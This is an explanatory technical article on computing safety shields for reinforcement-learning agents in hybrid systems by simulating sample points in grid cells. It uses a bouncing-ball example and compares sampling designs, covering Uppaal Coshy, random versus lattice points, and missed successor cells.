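# Building safety shields from simulations of sampled points in grid cells

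## Shields, hybrid systems and the reason for sampling

A safety shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and the system it controls, and blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state. Shields are useful when an agent has learned by trial and error to drive a car or run an oil pump, because such an agent may do very well on average without any guarantee about the worst case. Computing a shield requires a model of the controlled system, and if that system mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps, the exact computation is usually infeasible. A group at Aalborg University in Denmark therefore approximates it by dividing the states into boxes, simulating a few points from each box, and assuming that the system can reach only what the simulations reached.

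In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward large. It has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, so training itself can do damage. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that subtracting a penalty whenever something unsafe happens does not guarantee safety, even after training, when the agent only exploits what it has learned. This is because the penalty is averaged with the other rewards. If a violation loses 1,000 points and a reckless policy causes one in every 10,000 runs, the expected loss is a tenth of a point per run. The reckless policy is still preferred if it gains more than that elsewhere. A larger penalty raises the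 gain required, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it.

A shield enforces safety through a list of allowed actions for each state, rather than through the reward. A pre-shield gives the agent this list before it chooses, both during and after training. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces any forbidden action. An action is on the list only if the controller can still keep the system safe forever after taking it, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only relative to the model, so a shield cannot prevent a danger that the model leaves out.

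The systems here are hybrid. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, describe the state of such a system as a pair, with a discrete part (such as the position of a valve) and a continuous part (such as the water level in a tank). While the discrete part stays fixed, the continuous part follows a law of motion, often a differential equation. At a jump, either part can change instantly. In their example, the water level falls at 2 to 4 cm per second in one valve position and rises at 1 to 3 cm per second in the other.

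An agent steers such a system only at intervals, and the time between two consecutive decisions is called the control period. In the model used in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), each action produces a random trajectory that lasts exactly one period and may contain several flows and jumps. A safety property is then a set of allowed states, and a run is safe if the state at every decision time lies in that set. A violation between two decisions counts only if the state still shows it at the next decision, so a careful modeller makes violations change the state permanently.

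The real machine or process is called the plant. A black-box simulator is a program that imitates the plant. It takes a state and an action and returns a next state, but provides no equations to analyse.

### The bouncing ball

The Aalborg papers share a running example, a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Its state consists of the height p in metres and the velocity v in metres per second, with upward as the positive direction. In the 2023 version the ball starts at rest from a random height between 7 and 10 m. In the air it obeys

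p′ = v, v′ = −9.81,

so after t seconds of free flight the height is p + vt − (9.81/2)t² and the velocity is v − 9.81t. When the ball reaches the ground, its velocity jumps from v to −βv, where β is a random number drawn uniformly between 0.85 and 0.97. Each bounce thus costs the ball an unpredictable part of its energy.

Every 0.1 s the player chooses between two actions, *hit* and *nohit*. *Nohit* does nothing and has no penalty. *Hit* has a penalty of one point and works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. It makes a ball that is falling slower than 4 m/s fall at 4 m/s, and has no effect on a ball that is already falling faster. A ball rising at velocity v reverses direction, keeps most of its speed and gains 4 m/s from the hammer, so its new velocity is between −v − 4 and −0.9v − 4.

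The ball counts as dead once p ≤ 0.01 and |v| ≤ 1, and the safety property is the set of all other states. Other versions differ slightly in wording. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), the thesis in which the method first appeared, requires every impact to be faster than 1 m/s. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the dead ball its own discrete location, Stop, so that a violation between two decisions is still visible at the next one.

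In this toy example, the player must plan ahead. The ball has to leave the ground at about 8.9 m/s to climb back to 4 m, where the hammer can reach it. The hammer can never reach a slower ball, although that ball may bounce a dozen times or more without breaking the rules. The player also can't safely wait until the last moment. If the player hits the ball at the top of an arc of exactly 4 m, it reaches the ground at 9.7 m/s. If the bounce preserves only 85% of that speed, the ball climbs to 3.5 m, so the hammer can't reach it again.

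The ball is also a test of penalties. Brorholt trained agents with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 points per death and counted deaths in runs of 120 s, with a fresh ball after each death. After 12,000 training runs the median results were these:

| Agent | Deaths per run | Swings per run |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, penalty 10 | 5.06 | 0 |
| No shield, penalty 100 | 0.054 | 40.5 |
| No shield, penalty 1,000 | 0.006 | 39.5 |
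| Shield active during training | 0 | 36.9 |

With the lowest penalty, the agent learned never to swing. It lost about 50 points for five deaths, more than it would have lost for the roughly 40 swings needed to keep the ball alive throughout. Brorholt suspects that the learning algorithm gave too much weight to points lost in the short term. So the trouble comes partly from how the penalty for a death compares with the penalty for a swing, and partly from the fact that learners do not reliably find the best policy whatever the penalties are. With the highest penalty, there was still about one death in five and a half hours of play. On a second, simpler test problem, the same penalty reduced the observed violations to zero, but Brorholt does not take this as proof that none could occur.

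### Why the exact computation fails

To compute a shield for the ball, one first needs a finite picture of it. Lay a grid over the plane of heights and velocities. Each box of the grid is a cell, and the side length of a cell is the granularity. A cell C′ is a successor cell of C under action a if at least one state in C can end up in C′ one decision step later:

C →ₐ C′ if and only if there are states s in C and s′ in C′ with T(s, a)(s′) > 0,

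where T(s, a) is the probability density of the next state. With all these arrows in hand the rest is a finite problem that a computer can finish, and Brorholt and colleagues prove that a strategy which is safe on the exact arrows is safe for the original system too. The difficulty lies in finding the arrows. A cell contains infinitely many states, and whether any of them can get to C′ is a reachability question.

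For the ball and the action *nohit*, the question is whether C contains a state from which the ball either flies freely for 0.1 s and ends in C′, or hits the ground at some time t′ within the period, rebounds with some β between 0.85 and 0.97, and ends in C′ after the remaining 0.1 − t′ seconds. The 2023 paper assumes at most one bounce per period, which is reasonable because a ball that leaves the ground at 1 m/s stays up for 0.2 s. All the expressions are polynomials, so a procedure due to the logician Alfred Tarski can decide the question in principle, though the running time can grow doubly exponentially. In practice, Brorholt managed to eliminate the quantifiers (the "there is" clauses) for free flight, but with a bounce, the algebra package Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

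The ball is a relatively easy case. With trigonometric functions in the equations of motion, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. If time is unlimited, the problem can be undecidable even for much simpler motion. Henzinger and colleagues proved this for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks, with just one stopwatch added.

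Reachability can remain undecidable even over a bounded time, such as the single control period that each arrow in a shield covers. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) shows that a time limit makes the problem decidable for rectangular automata (where fixed intervals bound the rates and the jump conditions), provided that no variable ever decreases. If variables may both rise and fall, the problem is undecidable again, because the number of jumps in a fixed stretch of time has no upper bound and the jumps can encode an entire computation. Reachability also stays undecidable for random hybrid systems with quite simple features, even if only an approximate probability is needed, according to *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020).

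The question may still be answerable for a particular system, and a sound abstraction is still possible. Such an abstraction contains every true arrow and possibly some false ones, but it takes far more computing time. The sampling method gives up soundness and estimates the arrows by simulation. It places a few sample points in each cell, n per dimension, runs the simulator from each point for one control period under each action, and records the cells in which the runs end. It then treats the recorded arrows as a safety game, in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks any recorded successor cell. The safe cells are the largest set in which the controller can keep the game forever, and the shield is a table that maps each cell to the actions that keep the game inside that set. During operation, the shield looks up the cell of the current state and allows only those actions.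 A finite number of points can miss a successor cell, so the theorem about exact arrows no longer applies. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the method cannot give hard guarantees and instead tests the finished shield on large numbers of simulated runs.

Sampling from a simulator makes the method general. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shielding is well studied but little used. They attribute this to missing software links to the common learning frameworks and to the work of writing a symbolic model, which takes expertise that few practitioners of reinforcement learning have. Many engineering teams already have a simulator. Unusually, the method requires that the simulator can start from any state, such as a ball at 6.31 m rising at 2.07 m/s. Few physical systems can be started this way, so the samples come from a simulator.

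### From "barbaric" reachability to Uppaal Coshy

Brorholt's thesis calls the simulation step the "barbaric" method, after the late Oded Maler, a computer scientist who helped found the study of hybrid systems. In a memorial talk, *From Sensitive to Formal Barbaric Systems Biology*, Donzé (2019) explains that Maler used the word for some of his own approaches and meant "unsophisticated". One of them was to approximate a reachable set by running a batch of simulations, at a time when advanced geometry was in fashion. In another memorial talk, *Simulation-Based and Data-Driven Reasoning for CPS*, Deshmukh (2019) quotes Maler's recollection of a 1990s cartoon in which a control engineer calls a problem trivial and a theoretical computer scientist replies that it is undecidable. Deshmukh traces the simulation technique to two conference papers, a 2003 paper by Kapinski, Krogh, Maler and Stursberg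 and a 2007 paper by Donzé and Maler.

In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2007), Donzé and Maler also start from finitely many points, but for each trajectory they compute its sensitivity, meaning how far the trajectory shifts when its starting point shifts slightly. This gives the radius of a tube around the trajectory. If the tubes together cover everything the starting set can reach, and no tube touches a bad state, the system is safe. The radius is exact for affine dynamics (linear plus a constant term). For nonlinear dynamics it has an error that shrinks with the square of the spacing between the points. If a tube touches a bad state but its trajectory does not, the algorithm adds points and tries again. The later shield method also uses simulations but computes no tubes, so it lacks this argument about what happens between the samples.

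Brorholt turned to simulation because the algebra for the ball had failed, and completed the thesis at Aalborg in June 2022. The 2023 paper, written with Peter Gjøl Jensen, Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Florian Lorber and Christian Schilling, put the method into a general formal setting and added cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump as test cases. A follow-up, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), showed that a change of coordinates can make a system fit its grid better. In 2025 the method became Uppaal Coshy, a tool within the modelling and verification software Uppaal. The tool automatically computes a shield from the user's model, grid and safety query. The models may call external C code, in which case the simulator is a black box, whereas the thesis used known equations for the ball and always simulated the weakest possible bounce.

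Control theorists had meanwhile developed nearly the same abstraction for a different purpose. In *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) build finite models of continuous systems so that a computer can construct controllers that meet logical specifications. They address systems that have no closed-form model because they combine differential equations with lookup tables. They too divide the state space into boxes, choose a finite set of inputs, run the black box from points in each box and work out the successor boxes from the results. Their system is deterministic, whereas the Aalborg models may be random. Their specifications cover only finite stretches of time but can express more than safety, and their method involves no learning agent. The most important difference is that they draw the sample points at random, whereas Brorholt spaced them evenly. Random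 sampling supports a statistical bound, with a stated accuracy and confidence, on how much of a cell the samples missed, which even spacing by itself does not.

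## Recording which cells a simulation reaches

### The grid and its exact arrows

The grid depends on two vectors, each with one entry per dimension. The granularity vector γ holds the side lengths of a cell, and the offset vector ω holds the corner from which the counting starts. In k dimensions, the cell with index (j₁, …, jₖ) contains every state whose coordinate in each dimension i lies in the interval

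[ωᵢ + jᵢγᵢ, ωᵢ + (jᵢ + 1)γᵢ).

A cell's interval in each dimension includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state lies in exactly one cell. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues used one granularity for all dimensions, so height in metres and velocity in metres per second were divided equally finely, whether or not that suited the system. Coshy accepts a different granularity for each dimension. A grid that is too coarse may have no safe cells.

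Coshy's users list the variables and give each continuous one a lower bound, an upper bound and a number of intervals, rather than entering γ and ω directly, according to UPPAAL's manual page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues chose 1,300 intervals of velocity between −13 and 13 m/s and 550 intervals of height between 0 and 11 m, so every cell measures 0.02 m/s by 0.02 m. The ball's discrete location (in the air or stopped) adds a dimension with two values. A ball at 6.31 m that rises at 2.07 m/s lies in the cell with heights from 6.30 to 6.32 m and velocities from 2.06 to 2.08 m/s.

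The exact arrows between cells depend on which next states are possible, regardless of their probabilities. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* makes this explicit by replacing the probability distribution with the set δ(s, a) of all states that can follow s under a. An arrow leads from C to C′ if δ(s, a) overlaps C′ for some state s in C, even if only a tiny part of C leads there or reaching C′ takes a very unlikely bounce. This definition also covers free flight, where the next state is certain and has no probability density in the ordinary sense.

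The arrows also don't record the exact states where they start and end. If one arrow leads from C to C′ and another from C′ to C″, the second may start from a different state of C′ than the one where the first ended. The grid therefore contains paths that no real ball can follow, so even the exact abstraction is somewhat pessimistic.

### Nine simulations from one cell

The sampling algorithm replaces "some state of C" with "some sample point of C". With n points along each of k dimensions, each cell has nᵏ starting points. For each point, the program first applies the immediate effect of the action (a hit, for example, changes the ball's velocity at once). It then simulates until the next decision and records the cell that contains the final state.

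The simulation can use a formula or a general-purpose simulator. In the thesis, Brorholt solved the ball's motion by hand. A ball at height p with velocity v next meets the ground after (v + √(v² + 2 · 9.81 · p)) / 9.81 seconds. If that is longer than the control period, the free-flight equations give its height and velocity at the end of the period. Otherwise the program computes the bounce and repeats the calculation for the remaining time. Coshy instead runs Uppaal's built-in simulator, which integrates the equations numerically with a small error. Uppaal's *Options Menu* describes the settings that let users bound this error.

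For the cell around 6.31 m and 2.07 m/s, with n = 3 and the action *nohit*, Coshy uses nine points, which lie at the lower edge, in the middle and just short of the upper edge in each dimension. After 0.1 s, gravity has reduced each velocity by 0.981 m/s, so the ball rises at 1.079, 1.089 or just under 1.099 m/s, at heights between 6.457 and 6.479 m. Grid lines at 1.08 m/s and 6.46 m divide these ranges, so the nine end points lie in four cells, which in this case are all the successor cells.

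If the algorithm had simulated only the middle point, it would have recorded one of the four cells. The other three would have been missed successors, which are cells that some state can reach but no simulation reached. The two cells with velocities below 1.08 m/s are easy to miss because only the slowest twentieth of the starting velocities leads to them. Coshy finds them because some of its points lie exactly on the lower edge. The placement of the points therefore matters as well as their number.

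The recorded arrows form the sampled abstraction. If the simulator computes accurately, every recorded arrow is correct because a simulation followed it, so the only possible errors are missing arrows. A missing arrow takes a move away from the opponent in the safety game, which can make an action look safer than it would with the exact arrows of the same grid, but never more dangerous. A sound abstraction can err only by making an action look more dangerous.

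### Marking cells before the game starts

The safety game needs an initial label for each cell. In principle, a cell should be labeled safe only if every state in it satisfies the safety property. But Brorholt and colleagues let the user write almost any condition as the property, and Coshy has no symbolic method for checking such a condition over a whole cell, so it tests the cell's sample points and labels the cell safe if all of them pass.

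In the manual's water tank example, the level has to stay above 0 and below 10, and the grid divides the range from −1 to 11 into 24 intervals of 0.5. A level of 0.3 is safe, but it shares a cell with level 0, which is unsafe. One of the sample points lies at exactly 0, so the tool correctly labels the whole cell unsafe.

The test can also label an unsafe cell as safe. Suppose the cells are 1 m wide and a round obstacle with a radius of 10 cm lies midway between the sample points of one of them. With n = 3, the points are half a metre apart, so all nine pass and the cell counts as safe. More simulations of the motion won't correct this, because a simulation that ends inside the obstacle still ends in a cell labelled safe.

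The labels are exact if the model enters a discrete error location at every violation. Each cell belongs to a single location, so one sample point is enough to label the whole cell. Coshy's ball has such a location, Stop, whose cells are all unsafe from the start, while all other cells are safe. The grid in Brorholt's thesis had no such location, so Brorholt labelled a cell unsafe if it touched the ground and at least one of its two velocity limits was slower than 1 m/s. Under this rule, a cell that touches the ground and runs from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s would wrongly be labelled safe, but nobody would use a grid that coarse for this ball.

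### Three ways to sample a random outcome

The action *nohit* was easy to follow at 6 m because free flight involves no chance, but a hit from the same cell has a random outcome. A calculation with the 2023 rules on Coshy's grid gives 27 successor cells, spread over 13 velocity intervals. Nine simulations can record at most nine of them. A bounce has an even wider range of outcomes. A ball that reaches the ground at 6.8 m/s can leave it at any speed from 5.8 to 6.6 m/s, a range of about 40 cells.

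One remedy, which Brorholt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to treat the random number as an additional dimension. Each sample point then comes with several values of the bounce factor, say 0.85, 0.91 and 0.97, and the simulator runs once with each. If the values include both ends of the range, this reliably finds the extreme outcomes, but it can miss outcomes between them. After an impact at 6.8 m/s, for example, these three values put the ball about 20 cells apart. The number of runs also grows quickly. In the random walk, one of the other test problems, both the distance and the duration of a step are random, so a two-dimensional cell needs n⁴ runs instead of n². Someone also has to write the sampling code by hand for each model, and the samples cannot include both ends of the range if the noise is unbounded, as in a normal distribution.

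If one outcome is always the worst, simulating that one is enough. Brorholt did this in the thesis with the weakest bounce and the weakest hit. It needs only one run per point, and leaving out the other successor cells is safe if they are never worse than the recorded one. This is plausible for the ball, but Brorholt does not prove it. Brorholt notes that the timing of the decisions affects how much energy a hit can transfer. A slightly stronger bounce might therefore put the ball in a less convenient place at the next decision than the weakest one would. Some systems have no single worst value. The voltage converter has to stay within half a volt of 15 V, and the oil pump has both a minimum and a maximum volume, so a disturbance in either direction can be dangerous.

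Coshy repeats each simulation m times and lets the simulator draw the random numbers. Brorholt and colleagues chose this because Uppaal's modelling language is so rich that the tool could not easily detect where a model uses chance. The method works with any distribution, including unbounded ones, and the user only has to choose m. However, it can miss rare outcomes. If a run from a given point has probability q of reaching a certain cell, all m runs miss that cell with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. For m = 20 and q = 5%, that is 36%, though runs from other points in the starting cell may still reach it. On the random walk, Coshy used n = 4 and m = 20, which makes 320 runs per cell and action. If an outcome had a 1% chance from every point, all 320 runs would still miss it about 4% of the time.

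Brorholt and colleagues also used m = 20 for the voltage converter, but m = 1 for the ball, which they describe as having little random variation. That variation is large compared with a cell, though small compared with the whole range of velocities. If all nine points of a cell lead to a bounce, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine draws falls in the weakest tenth of the range, and weak bounces are the ones that can make the ball stop bouncing. For the hit at 6 m, the gaps are probably harmless, since even the slowest of the 27 outcomes rebounds to about 5.8 m after the weakest possible bounce.

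Despite these gaps, Brorholt and colleagues saw no ball stop bouncing in 10,000 test runs of 120 s each. The grid's pessimism may explain this, and Brorholt had already hoped it would make up for a few missing arrows. However, the agent in those runs had trained under the shield, and such an agent may rarely go near the shield's limits. The 2023 tests therefore used an agent that acts at random.

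### Leaving the grid

The grid is finite, but a player who keeps hitting the ball can drive it to any height, including beyond the top of the grid. In the thesis, Brorholt allowed every action outside the grid and enlarged the grid until every action was also allowed in the cells near its sides and top. This works for the ball because it is only in danger when it has too little energy.

Coshy sends every simulation that ends outside the bounds to a dummy cell, whose only arrows lead back to itself. The user can choose one of four ways to treat this cell. By default, the tool stops with an error, so the user has to set wider bounds or pick another option. The other options are to count the dummy cell as safe, count it as unsafe, or have the tool decide by testing sample points outside the bounds.

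Brorholt and colleagues tried the last option on the ball. One sample was a ball in the location Stop at a height of 22 m and a velocity of 26 m/s, a state that probably never occurs. Since Stop is unsafe, the tool marked the whole outside as unsafe, and the resulting shield prevented the player from hitting a ball that was already fast. When they marked the outside as safe instead, the shield became more permissive.

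The right setting depends on the system. If the outside counts as unsafe, the bounds become part of the safety property, even if the user didn't intend that. A ball dropped from 10 m, which the 2023 version allows as a start, exceeds 13 m/s before it lands, and the player cannot slow it down. With Coshy's bounds, the shield would have to treat that start as one it cannot keep safe. If the outside counts as safe, the game assumes that a ball that leaves the grid never comes back. This does little harm here because a real ball comes back with plenty of energy, but it would hide the danger in a system that can return to the grid in a dangerous state. The manual's water tank example uses a grid that extends slightly beyond the safe range, so moderate overflows land in ordinary unsafe cells and the problem does not arise for them.

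### Variables that are not in the grid

Every additional variable multiplies the number of cells, so users may want to leave some out. But the simulator can't start without a value for each variable, so Coshy takes the missing values from the model's initial state. The user must therefore choose that state carefully. According to the manual, leaving out state variables may produce an invalid strategy.

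Brorholt and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a variable can be dropped if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only keeps track of performance. The ball model has one variable of each kind. A clock measures the time since the last decision, so it is always 0 when the agent acts, and a counter tracks the cost of the hits.

In the cart-pole problem in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The grid covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the safety property concerns only the pole. Leaving out the cart's position and speed also requires that neither affects how the pole moves. This holds in the model's equations, so the omission is exact. The omission would no longer be exact if the cart could run into the end of its track.

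*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) shows what is needed to omit a variable soundly. Suppose a state has two binary variables and only (1, 1) is unsafe. If the second variable is omitted, the value 1 of the first can no longer count as safe, because the hidden variable might also be 1. If the hidden variable were instead set to a default of 0, the check would cover only (1, 0) and accept the value 1. For the same reason, the arrows must include the successors for every possible value of the hidden variable.

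This can be too strict to be useful. In their example of a line of cars, a car in the middle cannot prevent the one behind from crashing into it, so it has no safe shield unless we assume that the car behind has a shield too. A default value would have concealed this problem. If the initial state put the car behind at a comfortable distance, every simulation of a control period would start from that distance, and the method would produce a shield even though the assumption was missing.

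### What happens between two decisions

The 2023 method requires a fixed control period, whereas Coshy simulates until the controller next has a choice between several actions. In one variant of the ball example, Brorholt and colleagues let the time between decisions vary randomly between 0.05 and 0.1 s and obtained a slightly different shield. When this time is random, the m repetitions have to cover it along with the other random quantities.

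With either kind of timing, the algorithm records only where a simulation ends. Brorholt notes that a ball may pass through a cell that has no safe actions, as long as it isn't there at a decision point. This is usually harmless, because no action has to be chosen while the ball is in that cell, but a real violation can go unnoticed in the same way. A ball that leaves the ground at 0.9 m/s spends only about 13% of the hop in the lowest centimetre, where the 2023 version counts it as dead, so at the next decision it will probably be higher up and apparently alive. For the ball, this only delays detection, because its hops keep shrinking.

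Other violations begin and end between two recorded states, so the recording misses them. For example, a car may be 10 cm behind another, approaching it at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² while the car in front keeps its speed. If the model has no special rule for collisions, the cars overlap by 15 cm after half a second and are 10 cm apart again after a full second. With one decision per second, as in the line of cars, the states recorded at the start and end of that second both look safe. Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by putting both cars into a permanent "damaged" state as soon as the distance reaches zero, much like the location Stop for Coshy's ball.

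### The number of simulations

The number of simulations is

cells × actions × nᵏ × m,

where k counts only the continuous dimensions. If the user treats r random quantities as extra dimensions, nᵏ becomes nᵏ⁺ʳ and m is 1.

Coshy's grid for the ball has 1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. With two actions, n = 3 and m = 1, this gives 1,430,000 × 2 × 9 = 25,740,000 simulations, each covering a tenth of a second. This is an upper limit because half of the cells belong to the location Stop and are unsafe regardless of the simulation results. Brorholt and colleagues report 218 s for the entire synthesis. Their random walk has only 40,000 cells, but with 320 runs per cell and action it needs almost as many simulations, 25.6 million. Its synthesis took 82 s, probably because a step of the walk involves only a few random draws and no differential equation.

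The formula also shows why users are tempted to leave variables out. A third continuous variable with 100 intervals would multiply the number of cells for the ball by 100 and the number of points per cell by three. At the same speed, the computation would take about 18 hours instead of 218 s.

The simulations need to run only once. Brorholt computed all successor cells in advance and kept them in memory, because the solver passes over the whole grid many times and would otherwise repeat the simulations on every pass.

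## Where to place the sample points in a cell

Nine simulations per cell and action add up to 25.7 million for the ball, so each simulation should be as informative as possible. The sample points can form an evenly spaced lattice, be drawn at random, or lie only at the corners or only on the border of the cell. The number of simulations needed can differ by a factor of hundreds between these designs, and the best choice depends on the dynamics.

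### One cell with five successors

Take a grid of unit squares and the cell in which x and y both run from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose one decision step moves every state by the rule

(x, y) → (x + 0.1y + 0.93, y + 0.5).

Apart from the two constants, this describes the ball in free flight, where x is the height, y is the velocity, and the grid has the same granularity in both dimensions. In 0.1 s the height changes by a tenth of the velocity, so the square shears into a parallelogram.

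If each cell is named by its lower left corner, the parallelogram overlaps the five cells (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The four corners of the starting cell move to (0.93, 0.5), (1.93, 0.5), (1.03, 1.5) and (2.03, 1.5), ignoring the tiny shift that keeps the upper ones inside the cell. These end points lie in four of the five cells and miss (0, 1). A state reaches that cell only if y is at least 0.5 and x + 0.1y is below 0.07. These states form a triangle with corners at (0, 0.5), (0.02, 0.5) and (0, 0.7), whose area is ½ × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2% of the starting cell.

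A random point misses this triangle with probability 0.998, so N independent points all miss it with probability 0.998ᴺ. This probability falls to 1% at about 2,300 points (N = ln 0.01 / ln 0.998). With a 3 × 3 lattice that includes the border, nine points are enough to find the cell, because one of them, (0, 0.5), moves to (0.98, 1).

| Sample points | Number | Successor cells found |
|---|---|---|
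| Centre of the cell | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Corners | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 × 3 lattice including the border | 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Centres of nine equal squares | 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Random points on the border | about 90 | 5 of 5, with a 99% chance |
| Random points in the whole cell | about 2,300 | 5 of 5, with a 99% chance |

The fourth row shows that covering the cell evenly is not enough. With sample points at the centres of nine equal squares, no state is more than 0.24 from a sample point, compared with 0.35 for the lattice that includes the border. But the successors that are hard to find in this example come from slivers at the edge of the cell, where a grid line cuts a small piece off the image, and none of the centred points is near the edge.

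Such slivers also occur on the ball's real grid. With cells of 0.02 by 0.02, the cells in one of every ten velocity rows have a fifth successor under free flight, reached from about 1.1% of the cell. Finding it takes a 3 × 3 lattice of sample points, because no corner leads to it.

In the worked example, though, the 3 × 3 lattice finds the fifth cell only because the point (0, 0.5) is exactly a corner of the triangle. If the constant 0.5 in the rule becomes 0.49, the triangle still covers 0.18% of the cell, but that point now ends at (0.98, 0.99), in a cell already on the list, and the lattice misses the fifth cell. A 4 × 4 lattice finds it but a 5 × 5 lattice doesn't, so more points don't always help. Lattices can also miss cells for the ball on a grid of 0.01 by 0.01. In one in ten velocity rows, one successor cell is reached from only one eight-thousandth of the starting cell, and a lattice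 needs at least 12 points per dimension to find it.

### What random points add

Devonport and colleagues sample points independently at random. They can use any distribution with positive density everywhere in the cell, and the dynamics need not be smooth. The samples will eventually hit any region of positive size, although this may take many draws. Because the draws are independent, a long series without a surprise is evidence that the next draw is unlikely to bring one, which supports a bound on the missed mass.

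The fixed points of a lattice give no such evidence, since all nine points can end in one cell while every other state goes elsewhere. Ruling that out requires some knowledge of the dynamics between the points, such as the sensitivities that Donzé and Maler computed for their trajectories.

Even when random samples miss only a small probability mass, the missed region can extend far beyond everything they found, as Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. They study how well random end points recover the set that a system can reach from a given starting set. Finding the arrows out of a cell is the same problem over one control period. Sharp corners make it especially hard. In one experiment they compared a disc with a star whose tips had an angle of 15 degrees, and the star's reachable set came out less accurately at every sample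 size they tried. The star fills only 1/24 of a small circle centred on a tip, while the disc fills about half of a small circle centred on its edge. A square cell fills a quarter of a small circle centred on a corner, and a box in k dimensions fills 1/2ᵏ of a small ball, so random points become rarer near the corners as variables are added.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of random points needed for a fixed geometric accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension, however the estimate is computed from the end points. The number of lattice points, nᵏ, also grows exponentially, so this result is not a reason to prefer the lattice to random points.

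Points can also be drawn from the whole state space at once, rather than cell by cell. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) do this for a unicycle in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, with 10,000 draws over 1,000 equal cells. Each cell receives ten points on average, but the draws spread unevenly, and about ten cells can be expected to receive three or fewer. Peper and colleagues note that one cannot tell whether a transition missing from the samples is impossible or merely rare.

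A program can use both designs, with the lattice for the slivers at the edge and random points for the statistical bound, and record the arrows from both. The lattice can only add arrows, so it cannot raise the missed mass, and a bound that holds for the random points alone still holds for the combined record. A program can also draw more of the random points near the border, but the missed mass then refers to that distribution, so a small value gives less information about the middle of the cell.

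### Corners only

If the dynamics are affine, as they are for the ball in free flight, simulating a cell's corners is enough to determine where the whole cell goes. An affine map turns a box into a parallelogram (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) whose corners are the images of the box's corners. In the worked example, the corners failed only because the algorithm recorded the cells where they landed and ignored the cells in between.

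For linear dynamics, Peper and colleagues draw the smallest axis-aligned box around the corner images and count every cell it touches as a successor. In the example, this box runs from 0.93 to 2.03 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second, so it touches six cells, the five true successors and one false one, (2, 0). A polygon through the corner images touches exactly the five. Four simulations are then enough, provided the user knows that the map is affine, which can't be learned from a black-box simulator alone. Corners also give useful bounds for monotone systems, in which a larger starting state never leads to a smaller next state.

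Without such knowledge, sampling only the corners can be badly misleading. In one dimension, the rule x → 10x(1 − x) sends both ends of the cell from 0 to 1 to 0, but sends the middle to 2.5, two cells away. Peper and colleagues describe nonlinear maps as shearing, stretching and even folding a cell. This rule folds the cell, and both corners land on the same side of the fold.

Brorholt and colleagues tried two points per dimension (4 per cell) on the ball in 2023. With a granularity of 0.02, an agent that chose its actions at random found an unsafe run within a million episodes. With four points per dimension (16 per cell), it found none. The missing fifth successors in every tenth velocity row may have contributed to the failure, but the bounces may also have caused it. Using 4 points per cell instead of 16 only reduced the time to compute the shield from 2 minutes 14 seconds to 1 minute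 50 seconds. On a grid of 0.01, the random agent found no violation even with two points per dimension.

On the voltage converter, with a granularity of 0.05, two points per dimension gave a shield that passed its tests with a random agent. With three or four, the algorithm classed the initial state as unsafe and gave no shield. The additional points must have added transitions between cells that made the game unwinnable from the start, so the first shield existed only because those transitions were missing. Perhaps it still passed its tests because the extra transitions combined into paths that no real converter can follow. With a finer granularity of 0.02, the algorithm gave a shield for two, three and four points.

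### Why the border can be enough

The border of a cell determines the outline of its image if the map is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) states the theorem that a homeomorphism takes the boundary of a closed, bounded set onto the boundary of its image, and the interior onto the interior. An ordinary differential equation with unique solutions gives such a map, because two trajectories can never merge and each can be traced backwards. *Efficient space-time discretizations for tracking the boundaries of reachable sets* (2025) uses the same idea on uniform grids, where computing with boundaries alone gives the same result as computing with whole sets.

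Each successor cell therefore either touches the outline of the image or lies entirely inside it. The program can use border points to find the cells on the outline, but it must then fill in the cells inside. For example, if a step stretches a cell threefold and shifts it by half a cell, according to (x, y) → (3x + 0.5, 3y + 0.5), the image overlaps 16 cells. The outline touches only 12 of them, so no border point will land in the other four.

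The theorem concerns the entire border, but a program simulates only finitely many border points and can still miss a sliver between them. Sampling only the border also saves little work at the usual values of n, since the border contains 8 of the 9 points in a 3 × 3 lattice and 26 of the 27 in a 3 × 3 × 3 lattice. The saving is substantial only when n is large and there are few dimensions. For example, n = 10 in two dimensions requires 36 border points instead of all 100.

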